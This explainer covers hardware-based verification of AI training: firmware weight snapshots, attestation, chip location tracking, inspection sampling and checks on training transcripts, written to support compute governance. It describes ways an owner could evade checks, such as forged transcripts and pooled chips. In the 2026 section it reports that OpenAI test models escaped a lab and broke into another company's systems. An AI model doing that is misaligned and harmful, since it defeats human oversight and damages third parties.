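# Monitoring AI training through chips: firmware records, location checks and tracking who holds the hardware

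## What would be monitored, and why through the chip?

Chip-based monitoring of AI training uses the hardware to learn where AI chips are, who holds them and what they compute. A few of the methods are in use, but most are still proposals. An AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use in large numbers to train or run AI models. Governments want to know about the chips' location, holders and use for two reasons. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and its officials need to know whether exported chips stay with approved buyers in approved countries. Governments may also set rules on training the most capable models, in domestic law or by treaty, and would then need to check whether companies and other states comply.

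A common starting point for rules on training is the design that Yonadav Shavit proposed while at Harvard University, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The design relies on a few facts about how chips train models and on some standard computer security tools.

### Chips, weights and the size of a training run

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, that determine its behaviour. The weights start out random. The chips run a batch of examples through the network, measure the error in the output, calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error, and shift all the weights slightly in that direction. A large training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times over weeks or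 months. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model.

Large models have too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into shards and place one on each chip. A shard may contain millions or billions of values. The chips must constantly exchange results to stay synchronised, which is why data-centre chips have much faster links to one another than gaming graphics cards do. Shards matter for monitoring because the chips update them after every training step, so each chip in a run always holds a current piece of the model.

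The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of them per second at the precision common in training, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ per day. The number of chips a run needs follows from a division:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × days)

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the formula, a run of that size needs about 3,900 H100s for thirty days, or about 320 for a year. Real runs need more because chips never run at their peak rate the whole time. By Shavit's figures, ten H100s could have done the computation for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a year. A model with a trillion weights, trained on Chinchilla's recipe, would need about 4,000 H100s for a year.

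### Firmware, signatures, hashes and attestation

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. It runs beneath the operating system and the owner's programs, and on suitable hardware it can interrupt the chip's work and read its memory. A developer can change its training code at will, but the firmware normally comes from the chipmaker. That makes firmware a natural place for a logging function. Nvidia once used firmware to restrict what buyers could do with its graphics cards, by limiting cryptocurrency mining.

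The chipmaker uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the firmware file. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone alters the file, the check fails and the chip will not load it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms, reports that the H100 has this feature, known as secure boot. A signature shows who issued the firmware and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the firmware does anything useful for an inspector. A logging requirement would therefore work only if chipmakers refused to sign firmware without the logs.

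Hashing turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash, or find other data with the same hash. A company can therefore give an inspector the hash of a confidential file today without handing over the file. If the company produces the file a year later, the inspector can compute the hash again to check whether it is the same file.

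Remote attestation combines these tools. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of its identity and the firmware it runs, which a distant computer can check. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a commercial version, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. It collects a chip's temperature, power use, configuration and network delays, signs the data with a certificate that Nvidia installed during manufacture, and sends them to an Nvidia server. The method depends on the key staying secret, but a determined owner with physical possession of the chip may be able to extract it.

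### Why the chip

Ansari argues that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs can be detected because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can exclude buyers by stopping sales, and computing power can be measured in FLOP. Excludability depends on an unusually narrow supply chain. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or below, which efficient training requires. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the most advanced production.

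Code and weights can't be tracked this way. Anyone who has a file of weights can copy it without leaving a trace, and Shavit accepts that his scheme could do nothing about a forbidden model once somebody had trained it and passed it on. The scheme targets the training stage, when the developer still needs thousands of physical chips.

Data centres are large and hot, so they can be watched from outside, but this does not show what they are training. The same hardware can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons, and only the code and data differ. Shavit compares this with uranium: the same centrifuges produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and in what configuration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore has to inspect nuclear facilities, not just count them. Ansari notes that power readings alone are also not enough to distinguish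 AI training from a climate simulation.

The chip is not the only place to look for better evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set out six largely independent sources:

- security features built into the chips;
- taps on the network between chips;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
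- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The chip is judged to offer the clearest view of what a data centre is computing, but also to bring severe security problems, including suppliers that the other side does not trust. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing hardware, whereas insecure chips might need replacing. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The case for using the chip therefore rests on the quality of the evidence it provides, and is weaker if its records are easy to falsify.

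### Shavit's scheme in outline

Shavit describes a Prover, who trains models and wants to show that it has kept the rules, and a Verifier, who checks. In the domestic case, the Verifier is a government and the Prover is a company within its borders. The government can demand records, as it does for financial transactions, and can fine or prosecute the company. In the international case, two states, say the United States and China, agree to limit some kind of model, and each is Prover for its own chips and Verifier for the other's. Russia and the United States accepted something comparable under the START treaties, which let each inspect the other's missiles at random. The international case is much harder because a state can employ professional hackers and make several companies pool their chips for one secret run. It may also suspect the other side's chipmaker of hiding a back door in the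 firmware.

In both cases, the assumption is that the Prover may cheat, but only if it can still appear compliant. The scheme therefore only has to make a forbidden run likely to be discovered, rather than block it, and it does this with measures in three places.

- **On the chip**, firmware saves a copy of the shard in memory at random moments (a weight snapshot), together with its hash.
- **At the data centre**, the Prover keeps a training transcript of every run: the settings, the order of the data and the intermediate weights. It first reports only hashes of these. Prover and Verifier later check, on an isolated set of chips that both trust, whether the transcript would really have led to the snapshot.
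- **In the supply chain**, governments follow each chip from the factory to its owner and enter it in a chip-owner directory, from which the Verifier draws a random sample for physical inspection.

None of the three is much use alone. If the Verifier had only the transcripts, the Prover could hand over those of its lawful runs and withhold the rest, and the Verifier would have no snapshots from the chips to check them against. With the snapshots but no transcripts, an inspector would have the fingerprint of one fragment of a model without knowing what the other fragments contain or how many there are, and couldn't tell a forbidden run from a student's experiment. If the transcripts and snapshots both worked perfectly but nobody tracked the chips, a Prover could declare ten thousand chips, use those honestly, and train the forbidden model on another ten thousand at a site the Verifier didn't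 know about.

Together, these measures leave a Prover few ways to hide a violation. The run has to take place on chips that the Verifier knows about, and those chips log snapshots. The Prover must provide a matching transcript for every snapshot an inspector finds. That transcript either exposes the violation or is false, in which case it should fail the check. A Prover that wipes the logs or tampers with the chips risks leaving physical damage on one of the sampled chips. Refusal to cooperate would count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

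An authentic transcript would let the Verifier enforce many rules, because it would show how much computation the run used, whether the data included material such as code for breaking into computers, and how much of the training relied on a particular technique. The Verifier could also have the finished model tested for dangerous abilities. Shavit presents the scheme as an outline with open problems, the largest being that nobody had a proven method for telling an authentic transcript from a carefully made fake.

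### Where a chip is, and what it computed

Export controls and rules on training both need chips with identifiers that nobody can forge, and both benefit from a record of who owns the chips, but they require different information. An export-control officer needs to know whether a chip has been diverted, meaning moved to a buyer or country for which it had no authorisation. The officer can determine this from the chip's identity, owner and location, without learning anything about the owner's models. The Chip Security Act, US legislation on verifying the location of exported chips, concerns this kind of check. A treaty inspector, by contrast, needs to know what the chip computed, which involves the owner's most valuable secrets.

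Tracking where chips are does little to help monitor how they are used, and vice versa. A chip can be at the location on its export licence and still be used to train a forbidden model, perhaps by a customer renting it from another country. The US Commerce Department has separate rules on such remote access. Better evidence about use could, however, change export policy. Shavit suggests that if Chinese companies could prove that they used chips only for agreed purposes, the US and Chinese governments might prevent or reverse some restrictions. Baker and colleagues likewise present verified use as an alternative to bans on whole countries.

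Only location checks are in regular use. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres, but it can also estimate a chip's location from its operating data and network delays (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The tool was voluntary at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. At the time of the announcement, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Nvidia is to use it to verify identities and locations during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),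 the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The company has not disclosed what happens to customers that don't comply.

Recording what chips compute remains a proposal. In April 2026 Ansari rated export controls as deployable immediately and software location checks as near-term. Ansari placed proof of training, including Shavit's snapshots and transcripts, in a lower class for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, along with on-chip meters that would count FLOP. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms of this kind would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough of the chips in use.

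### Interest in 2026

Pressure to close that gap grew during 2026, at first from inside the AI industry. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and broken into another company's systems (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate pause. It did not mention chips, and the signatories had no common plan. One OpenAI researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* did not know what form the tools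 should take.

The letter's reasoning nonetheless points towards verification. According to the letter, competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Baker and colleagues had similarly argued that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can confirm that their rivals are doing the same.

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave the same outline, and neither account mentions inspecting training runs. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese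 summary of the meeting promised closer cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Washington had announced new curbs on chip exports days earlier. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

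## How could firmware record what a chip is training?

An inspector who wants to know what a chip has been training needs evidence that the owner could not choose or prepare. Shavit proposes that firmware collect this evidence by saving the shard of weights held in the chip's memory at random moments, on average once every ten days.

A shard makes good evidence because a different training run has almost no chance of producing the same one. Its values depend on the model's random starting weights, the training data and their order, and the settings of the run. Even if each value could only be 0 or 1, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards.

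### From the interrupt to the inspection

Shavit's mechanism works in five steps:

1. At every tick of the chip's clock, there is a very small chance that the firmware triggers an interrupt, a signal that makes the chip stop its current work.
2. The chip freezes briefly, and the firmware locates the part of memory that holds the weights.
3. The firmware sends a copy of the weights to the host, the general-purpose processor that manages the chip. The host saves the copy in the owner's own long-term storage.
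4. The firmware computes a hash of the same weights with a publicly agreed hash function.
5. The firmware writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip, which no other program can change, or the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The chip then goes back to work.

Keeping the hash on the chip suits data centres that have no connection to the outside world. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so a chip that took a snapshot every ten days for five years would need only about 6 kilobytes to store all the hashes. If the chip sends the hash to a server instead, it can't resume work until the server acknowledges receipt, so the owner can't suppress a log by blocking the connection. However, waiting for the server lengthens the pause, and a server failure could hold up every training run that depended on it.

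The timing has to be random because the owner controls the other software on the chip. If the firmware copied the weights every day at noon, the owner's software could replace the real weights with those of a harmless model at 11:59 and reverse the swap a minute after noon. With random interrupts, the chance of a snapshot is the same at every moment, so the owner can't use past snapshots to predict the next one. Shavit also considers having a central server order the snapshots, but he leaves open the problem that the order would have to travel through the owner's network, where the owner could hold it back until the swap was complete.

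The owner keeps the full copy of the weights and could alter or delete it. But an altered copy would no longer match the hash, and when an inspector later finds the hash, the owner has to produce the matching copy. The hash therefore commits the owner to that shard from the moment of the snapshot, without revealing anything about the weights to the Verifier.

Inspectors would need the copy as well as the hash. They check a snapshot by repeating part of the training from the owner's records, but small variations in the hardware mean the repeat doesn't produce exactly the same weights. A hash can only show whether two sets of data are identical, so inspectors need the weights themselves to see whether they are close.

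The owner would report the hash of each snapshot to the Verifier, along with the hashed transcript. The Verifier would then inspect its random sample of chips, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. An owner that did not want inspectors in its data centre might prefer the neutral site. Chips usually sit in servers that technicians can easily remove, and the owner could take out the storage drives before transport. The inspector would first check that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, which would also show that the owner had not secretly sold the chip. The inspector would then read the hashes on the chip, compare them with the owner's reports and look for signs of tampering.

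Some monitoring of this kind might not need new hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a firmware or driver update could add it, using existing features such as secure boot. Snapshots require more. The chip must reject unsigned firmware, attest to the version it runs and sign messages, and the firmware must be able to interrupt the chip and read its memory. The chip must also block a return to older firmware, because chipmakers have already signed versions that don't log anything. If a chip has no attestation hardware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching it to a host processor that has it, which would manage the snapshots.

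### The cost of the pauses

For a single chip, a pause of one second every ten days is negligible. In a synchronised training run, however, all the other chips may have to wait when one freezes. The cost therefore depends on the number of chips in the run. For 100,000 synchronised chips:

100,000 chips × 0.1 snapshots per chip per day = 10,000 pauses per day

If each pause stalled the whole run for one second, the run would lose 10,000 of the 86,400 seconds in a day, or about 12%. Shavit warns that the freezing may become burdensome but does not estimate how long a pause would last, so one second is an illustration. At the same rate, a run on 4,000 chips would lose about 0.5% of its time. A million chips would need 100,000 seconds of pauses per day, more than a day contains. The largest clusters could not use the basic design unless the pauses were much shorter or rarer.

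Shavit expects chip owners to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. The overhead includes storage and checking transcripts as well as the pauses. He adds that very strict verification may have made states less likely to comply with arms control agreements in the past.

Shortening the pause would reduce the loss. The firmware can compute the hash quickly if it uses the chip's own processing power. It might also copy the weights to a spare part of the chip's memory, let training resume, and send the copy to the host in the background, though the developer couldn't use that memory for training. Pauses of a tenth of a second would reduce the loss to about 1.2%.

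The Verifier could also cut the loss to 1.2% by asking for only one snapshot per chip every hundred days, but it would then have to inspect more chips, because more of them would have empty logs.

Having all the chips in a run take their snapshots at the same moment would save more, because they would share a single pause. The run would then stop once every ten days instead of 10,000 times a day. But the chips would need a common signal, which brings back the problem of the owner intercepting it. The snapshots would also no longer be independent, so at the same average rate, the chance of 100,000 chips going a month without a single snapshot would rise from practically zero to 5%.

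Owners would also have to store the copies until the Verifier had finished its checks. If a shard took up 10 gigabytes, 10,000 snapshots would add 100 terabytes a day.

### How many chips to inspect

A single incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run. The Verifier therefore only has to inspect enough chips to be likely to find one. Shavit gives the number as:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · Tₘ/T

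The symbols mean the following:

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of catching the run that the Verifier wants to achieve.
- H is the size of the training run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the total number of chips from which the Verifier draws the sample.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
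- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days, and also the longest time that may pass between the end of the run and its discovery.

The formula is based on q, the probability that a single inspection exposes the run. A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a probability of H/(aTC) of belonging to it. The chip must also have taken a snapshot during the monitoring period, and the probability that it took none is e^(−f·Tₘ). At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip takes three in a month on average and has a 5% chance of taking none, so 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is 95%. Multiplying H/(aTC) by 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) gives q.

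The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. The Verifier wants this to be at most 1 − p, so n must be at least ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q). These inspections can be spread over the whole run, so each monitoring period needs nTₘ/T of them.

Shavit applies the formula to past and projected models, assuming H100 chips, 0.1 snapshots a day and a 90% chance of detection. PaLM is a language model Google presented in 2022. The last three rows are projections for models with 280 billion, one trillion and ten trillion weights, trained on Chinchilla's recipe. A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run within a year.

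| Training run | Size in FLOP | H100s needed for one year | Inspections per year if the owner has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
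| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

The caption in Shavit's paper gives T as 30 days, but the figures can be reproduced only with a 365-day training run and a 30-day monitoring period.

When a run uses a small share of the chips, the number of inspections per year in the table is about 2.4 times the number of such runs that all the chips together could complete in a year. A hundred times as many chips therefore require about a hundred times as many inspections. A run ten times as large requires only a tenth as many, so the method works well for the largest runs and badly for small ones.

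A more recent example is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. One published estimate puts its training run at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the world has ten million chips as fast as an H100. The run would need at least 15,900 of them for a year, or 0.16% of the total. After a month, 95% of those chips would contain a snapshot, so a randomly chosen chip would have a 0.15% chance of exposing the run. The Verifier would need about 1,530 inspections a year, or 126 a month, for a 90% chance of catching it.

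The figure of ten million chips is a round number, and the real total may be higher. Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. Twenty million chips would require about 3,000 inspections a year. For ten million chips, cutting the snapshots to one every hundred days would raise the number of inspections from 1,530 a year to about 5,600. The higher figure is an upper limit, because hashes stay on the chip and a long training run would add more of them each month.

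#### Longer runs, limits and pooled chips

Using fewer chips for longer does little to help the owner avoid detection. The run in the example could take 193,000 chips for a month or 15,900 for a year. Spreading it over a year makes each inspection about a twelfth as likely to include one of the chips, but gives the Verifier twelve months of inspections instead of one. These effects almost cancel out, so about 125 inspections a month are enough in either case. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to a hundred times its length would reduce the probability of detection by less than 5%.

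An owner also gains nothing by spreading the run over so many chips that most of them finish their part before taking a snapshot. The total chip time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too. The snapshots are distributed over more chips, so an inspector is more likely to pick a chip that holds one.

The formula also assumes that the run goes well past the legal limit. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could still have stopped in time. If the limit is H, a run that stops just above H leaves hardly any incriminating snapshots. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach 2H, whose second half leaves as much evidence as a complete run of size H.

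In the example, with a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,530 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. For the same chance of catching a run that only just reaches the limit, the Verifier would halve H, which doubles the inspections to just over 3,000. A Verifier that wanted to catch a run before it finished could use an even lower value. Shavit thinks the gap between the limit and 10²⁷ FLOP may not matter much, because a model's performance improves at best logarithmically with more computation.

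Collusion between owners is a more serious problem. Suppose the ten million chips belong to a hundred owners with 100,000 each. If one owner carried out the whole run, about 15 inspections of its chips over a year would give a 90% chance of catching it. If all hundred owners secretly contributed 159 chips each, 15 inspections of one owner's chips would give about a 2% chance of catching that owner.

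Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the world's chips. In this example, that means 15 inspections at each of the hundred owners, or about 1,500 in total. Smaller runs would require an impractical number of inspections. By Shavit's figures, catching a run the size of GPT-3 anywhere among ten million chips would take over two million inspections a year.

#### Comparison with nuclear inspectors

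To judge whether worldwide inspection is realistic, Shavit compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The Verifier would need about 232,000 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. That would take 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year, which is easier when owners bring the chips to a central place. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

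For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five inspectors could cover the same chips. The rate of 1,000 chips a year is an assumption, and the figures leave out the staff who would check the training transcripts and update the directory of chip owners. The number of inspectors would grow as chips became faster, and if better algorithms forced governments to lower the limit.

### What to log, and on which chips

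All these numbers are valid only if the firmware logs the right data and every chip that could join a large run takes part, neither of which is easy to arrange.

A chip's memory holds training data, intermediate results and other values besides the weights, and each training program arranges them differently. Shavit suggests that the owner could declare where the weights are. The firmware would log that region together with the compiled program on the chip, and the Verifier could later match the compiled program to the owner's source code and work out where the program actually kept the weights. The developers of common tools such as PyTorch, a software library for building and training models, might make this easier by changing how their programs allocate memory. If the source code is secret, the comparison would need a confidential procedure like the one for training transcripts.

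A stricter alternative would be for the firmware to run only programs that a server trusted by the Verifier had checked and signed. Apple uses a similar method to control which apps run on its devices. The Verifier would then know in advance where the weights were, but the owner would need approval for every change to its code on the chip.

Many owners also use AI chips for climate models and other scientific computing, which may involve no weights. According to Shavit, firmware has no straightforward way to detect whether a chip is training a neural network. Inference, the use of a finished model, is easier to handle because a snapshot of the chip's memory can capture the weights. For non-AI programs, he suggests that the compilers that translate them for the chip could sign their output. Alternatively, every chip could occasionally log some of its memory and code, and inspectors would later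 determine which logs came from a large training run.

Later work has looked for outward signs of training, such as power consumption, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers using such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. This result applies to data centres whose users cooperate, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who try to disguise training. An error rate of one job in twenty is also high when the training run being sought may occupy less than one chip in five hundred.

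*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines the same signals with hostile states in mind. An owner could disguise how intensively its chips are working by training less efficiently. This might add 20% to the cost, which a state could afford. Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to the code while the owner runs its usual, permitted work. The inspectors would record the power and network readings as a reference, and would ask to see the code again if later readings differed too much. Monitoring could also check whether the weights in memory keep changing, as they do during training but not during inference. Scher and Thiergart think this could be useful, but they could not tell how it would work in practice or how reliable it would be.

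A snapshot alone doesn't reveal the size of a training run, so owners would have to keep transcripts of small runs too, including those at universities and small companies. Shavit would like to exempt some chips for education and small-scale research, where compliance would be prohibitively expensive.

But even a small exemption could allow a large training run. If governments exempted 1% of ten million chips, those 100,000 chips could together perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. The exemption would be safe only if nobody could connect the chips into one cluster. Shavit suggests restricting the connections between them but doesn't explain how an inspector could later check how an owner had connected its chips.

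As a partial answer, Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres could arrange chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cabling in person and leave cameras to watch it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could be ready within one to two years, although new training methods that need less communication between chips could make it ineffective.

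Shavit accepts that some chips will have to stay outside the scheme until someone solves these problems. The Verifier could then conclude only that no forbidden run took place on the chips owners had allowed it to monitor, and would have to press owners to include more chips over time.

### Designs since 2023

No working prototype of on-chip weight logging was publicly known by late 2026. Scher and Thiergart rated its feasibility as medium in 2024 and estimated it would take one to five years to develop. The only earlier work they cited for it was Shavit's. They thought logging was worth attempting on existing chips even if the chips' security was imperfect.

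Baker and colleagues have outlined a broader record of a chip's work, the hardware-backed workload certificate, which is a signed statement of what code and data produced a given model or output. To locate the weights, their design has the owner make a declaration whenever a program is loaded. The owner states whether the program is for training or inference and which parts of memory, or which packets of data, will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The firmware and operating system then check this claim against the code and the movement of data. During training, for example, the chips regularly combine their updates to the weights, which produces a recognisable pattern of communication.

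The firmware examines activity inside the cluster instead of treating the cluster's output as the trained model, because an owner could encode forbidden weights in output that looks harmless. Reliably identifying weights that an owner has disguised is still an unsolved problem.

Baker and colleagues also consider owners who delete or withhold certificates. A chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued, so that an inspector would notice a missing one. The Verifier could also compare the total computing time recorded on the certificates with the time the owner's chips could have supplied. If the chips had been running almost continuously, the owner would have to hand over every certificate to account for that time. A chip might also limit its own functions until it received confirmation that the Verifier had its latest certificate. An owner could still add chips without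 the required firmware to a cluster, so each chip would have to check that the others were running that firmware.

Simpler versions of such records already exist. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source implementation of workload certificates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a method from the company EQTY that uses the secret keys built into the host processor and the AI chip. These keys sign a record of the software present at the start, and also a temporary key that signs any code or data loaded later for training. Unlike a weight snapshot, this method records what went into the chip, not the state of the model partway through training. It is relatively quick to deploy but probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access. It might still be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find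 it difficult to hide a major effort to break the system, and it could be used between states while better hardware is being developed.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes moving the recording to a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip. It would issue receipts recording what data the chip processed and how. Other guarantee processors could combine receipts from many chips into a statement about the whole run, such as how the developer produced a particular model. Scher and Thiergart note that such a processor could also save snapshots of the chip's memory, and they think one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. According to Ansari, nobody has yet worked out how much passing all of a chip's communication through a second processor would slow the chip down.

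A record of inference could be a certificate that links each output of a model to the input and weights that produced it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no vendor that sells such certificates and rated the idea "requires R&D", the same rating Ansari gave to proof of training.

In principle, cryptography could replace much of this hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing private data, and the Verifier doesn't have to trust the chipmaker. Shavit rejected this method in 2023 because it was too inefficient for large training runs, and it remains very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small part of an existing model, takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is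 about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A snapshot provides much weaker evidence, but it would slow training by only about an eighth, even in the example with one-second pauses.

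## How would an inspector know that a training record is true?

An inspector can only use a snapshot together with the training transcript that the owner supplies for it. The transcript includes checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's weights that developers save at intervals during a run. But the owner could write a false transcript. In Shavit's simplest example, the owner claims that the shard was part of the random starting weights and that no training had yet taken place.

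The most thorough check would be to repeat the entire run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined, as *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out. A complete repeat also wouldn't match the original weights exactly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test a transcript by checking only parts of it.

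### Re-running parts of a run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only short stretches of the training. They wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a model that somebody else had stolen, and companies to be able to check training work they had handed out to others. The method has four steps:

1. During training, the Prover saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also records the settings and the data for each step, and hashes the data so that it can't substitute other data later.
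2. The Verifier uses a statistical test to check that the starting weights look random.
3. The Verifier picks some of the segments between neighbouring checkpoints. It loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment and repeats the k steps with the recorded data.
4. The Verifier compares the recomputed weights, W′, with the reported ones, W, and accepts the segment if ‖W′ − W‖ < ε.

The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights, usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance ε must be larger than the differences that the hardware causes by chance, but smaller than those that different data or settings would cause.

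Jia and colleagues measured how much room this leaves by training ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on 50,000 pictures, then repeating the training with the same starting weights and data order. After all 78,000 steps, the two sets of weights were about 95% as far apart as those of two unrelated models. When they repeated single steps, the distance was only about 0.1% of that between unrelated models. Comparing complete runs would therefore prove almost nothing, but short segments match closely. With one checkpoint per pass through the data, which many developers save anyway, the distance was still well below that between unrelated models.

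In the original method, the Verifier re-runs the segments with the largest weight changes. Later papers showed how to construct false records that pass this check. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the Verifier picks the segments at random, so the Prover can't know which ones will be safe to falsify.

Suppose 5% of the segments are false and each would fail if the Verifier re-ran it. The chance that n random re-runs all miss them is 0.95ⁿ. For n = 45 this is just under 10%, so 45 re-runs have a 90% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only 1% of the segments were false, the Verifier would need 230 re-runs for the same chance. If 5% were false but each failed only half the time, it would need 91.

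These numbers hardly depend on the length of the run, so dividing the run into more segments reduces the share that must be repeated. With 1,000 segments, 45 re-runs repeat 4.5% of the original computation. With 10,000 segments, they repeat only 0.45%, but the owner has to store 10,000 terabytes of checkpoints instead of 1,000, assuming one terabyte each. Random checks would also probably miss a single false segment, since 45 re-runs out of 1,000 segments would have only a 4.5% chance of finding it.

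### When the Prover knows the true record

Proof-of-Learning is meant to stop a cheat who has only the finished model and wants to produce a training record with less computation than the training took. Shavit's Prover carried out the real run, so it can start from the true transcript when writing a false one. It may also be willing to use more computation than the original run did, because a state might accept twice the expense to keep a forbidden model secret. Shavit calls the task of checking such a Prover's record Proof-of-Training-Transcript.

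A good protocol accepts true transcripts almost every time. The Verifier needs little computing time to check a transcript (at most J), while a Prover would need a very large amount (at least F) to produce a false transcript that reliably passes. Shavit left finding a provably secure and efficient protocol to later research.

Re-running segments will not expose every false transcript, because some false transcripts can be reproduced. Baker and colleagues give the example of a Prover that hides finished weights in the "training data" and submits "training" code that copies them into the model. An inspector who ran this code would get exactly the reported weights. The rules therefore have to define what counts as legitimate training, and Shavit proposes several aids.

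One safeguard is to require that training start from weights produced by a public random-number generator using a short number called a seed. The Verifier can then regenerate the weights and check that they match exactly. A Prover then couldn't present a half-trained model as a fresh start, or report one long run as several short ones that each stay below the legal limit.

The Prover could also be required to commit to its settings and data before training. The chip's firmware would log a hash of them, proving that the commitment came before the weight snapshot. When the Prover commits, it can't yet know the snapshot's weights, so it can't choose false data that would lead to them.

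Finally, the Verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The Prover then has to hand over its transcript without knowing every test it must pass, which may deter cheating even if none of the tests is perfect.

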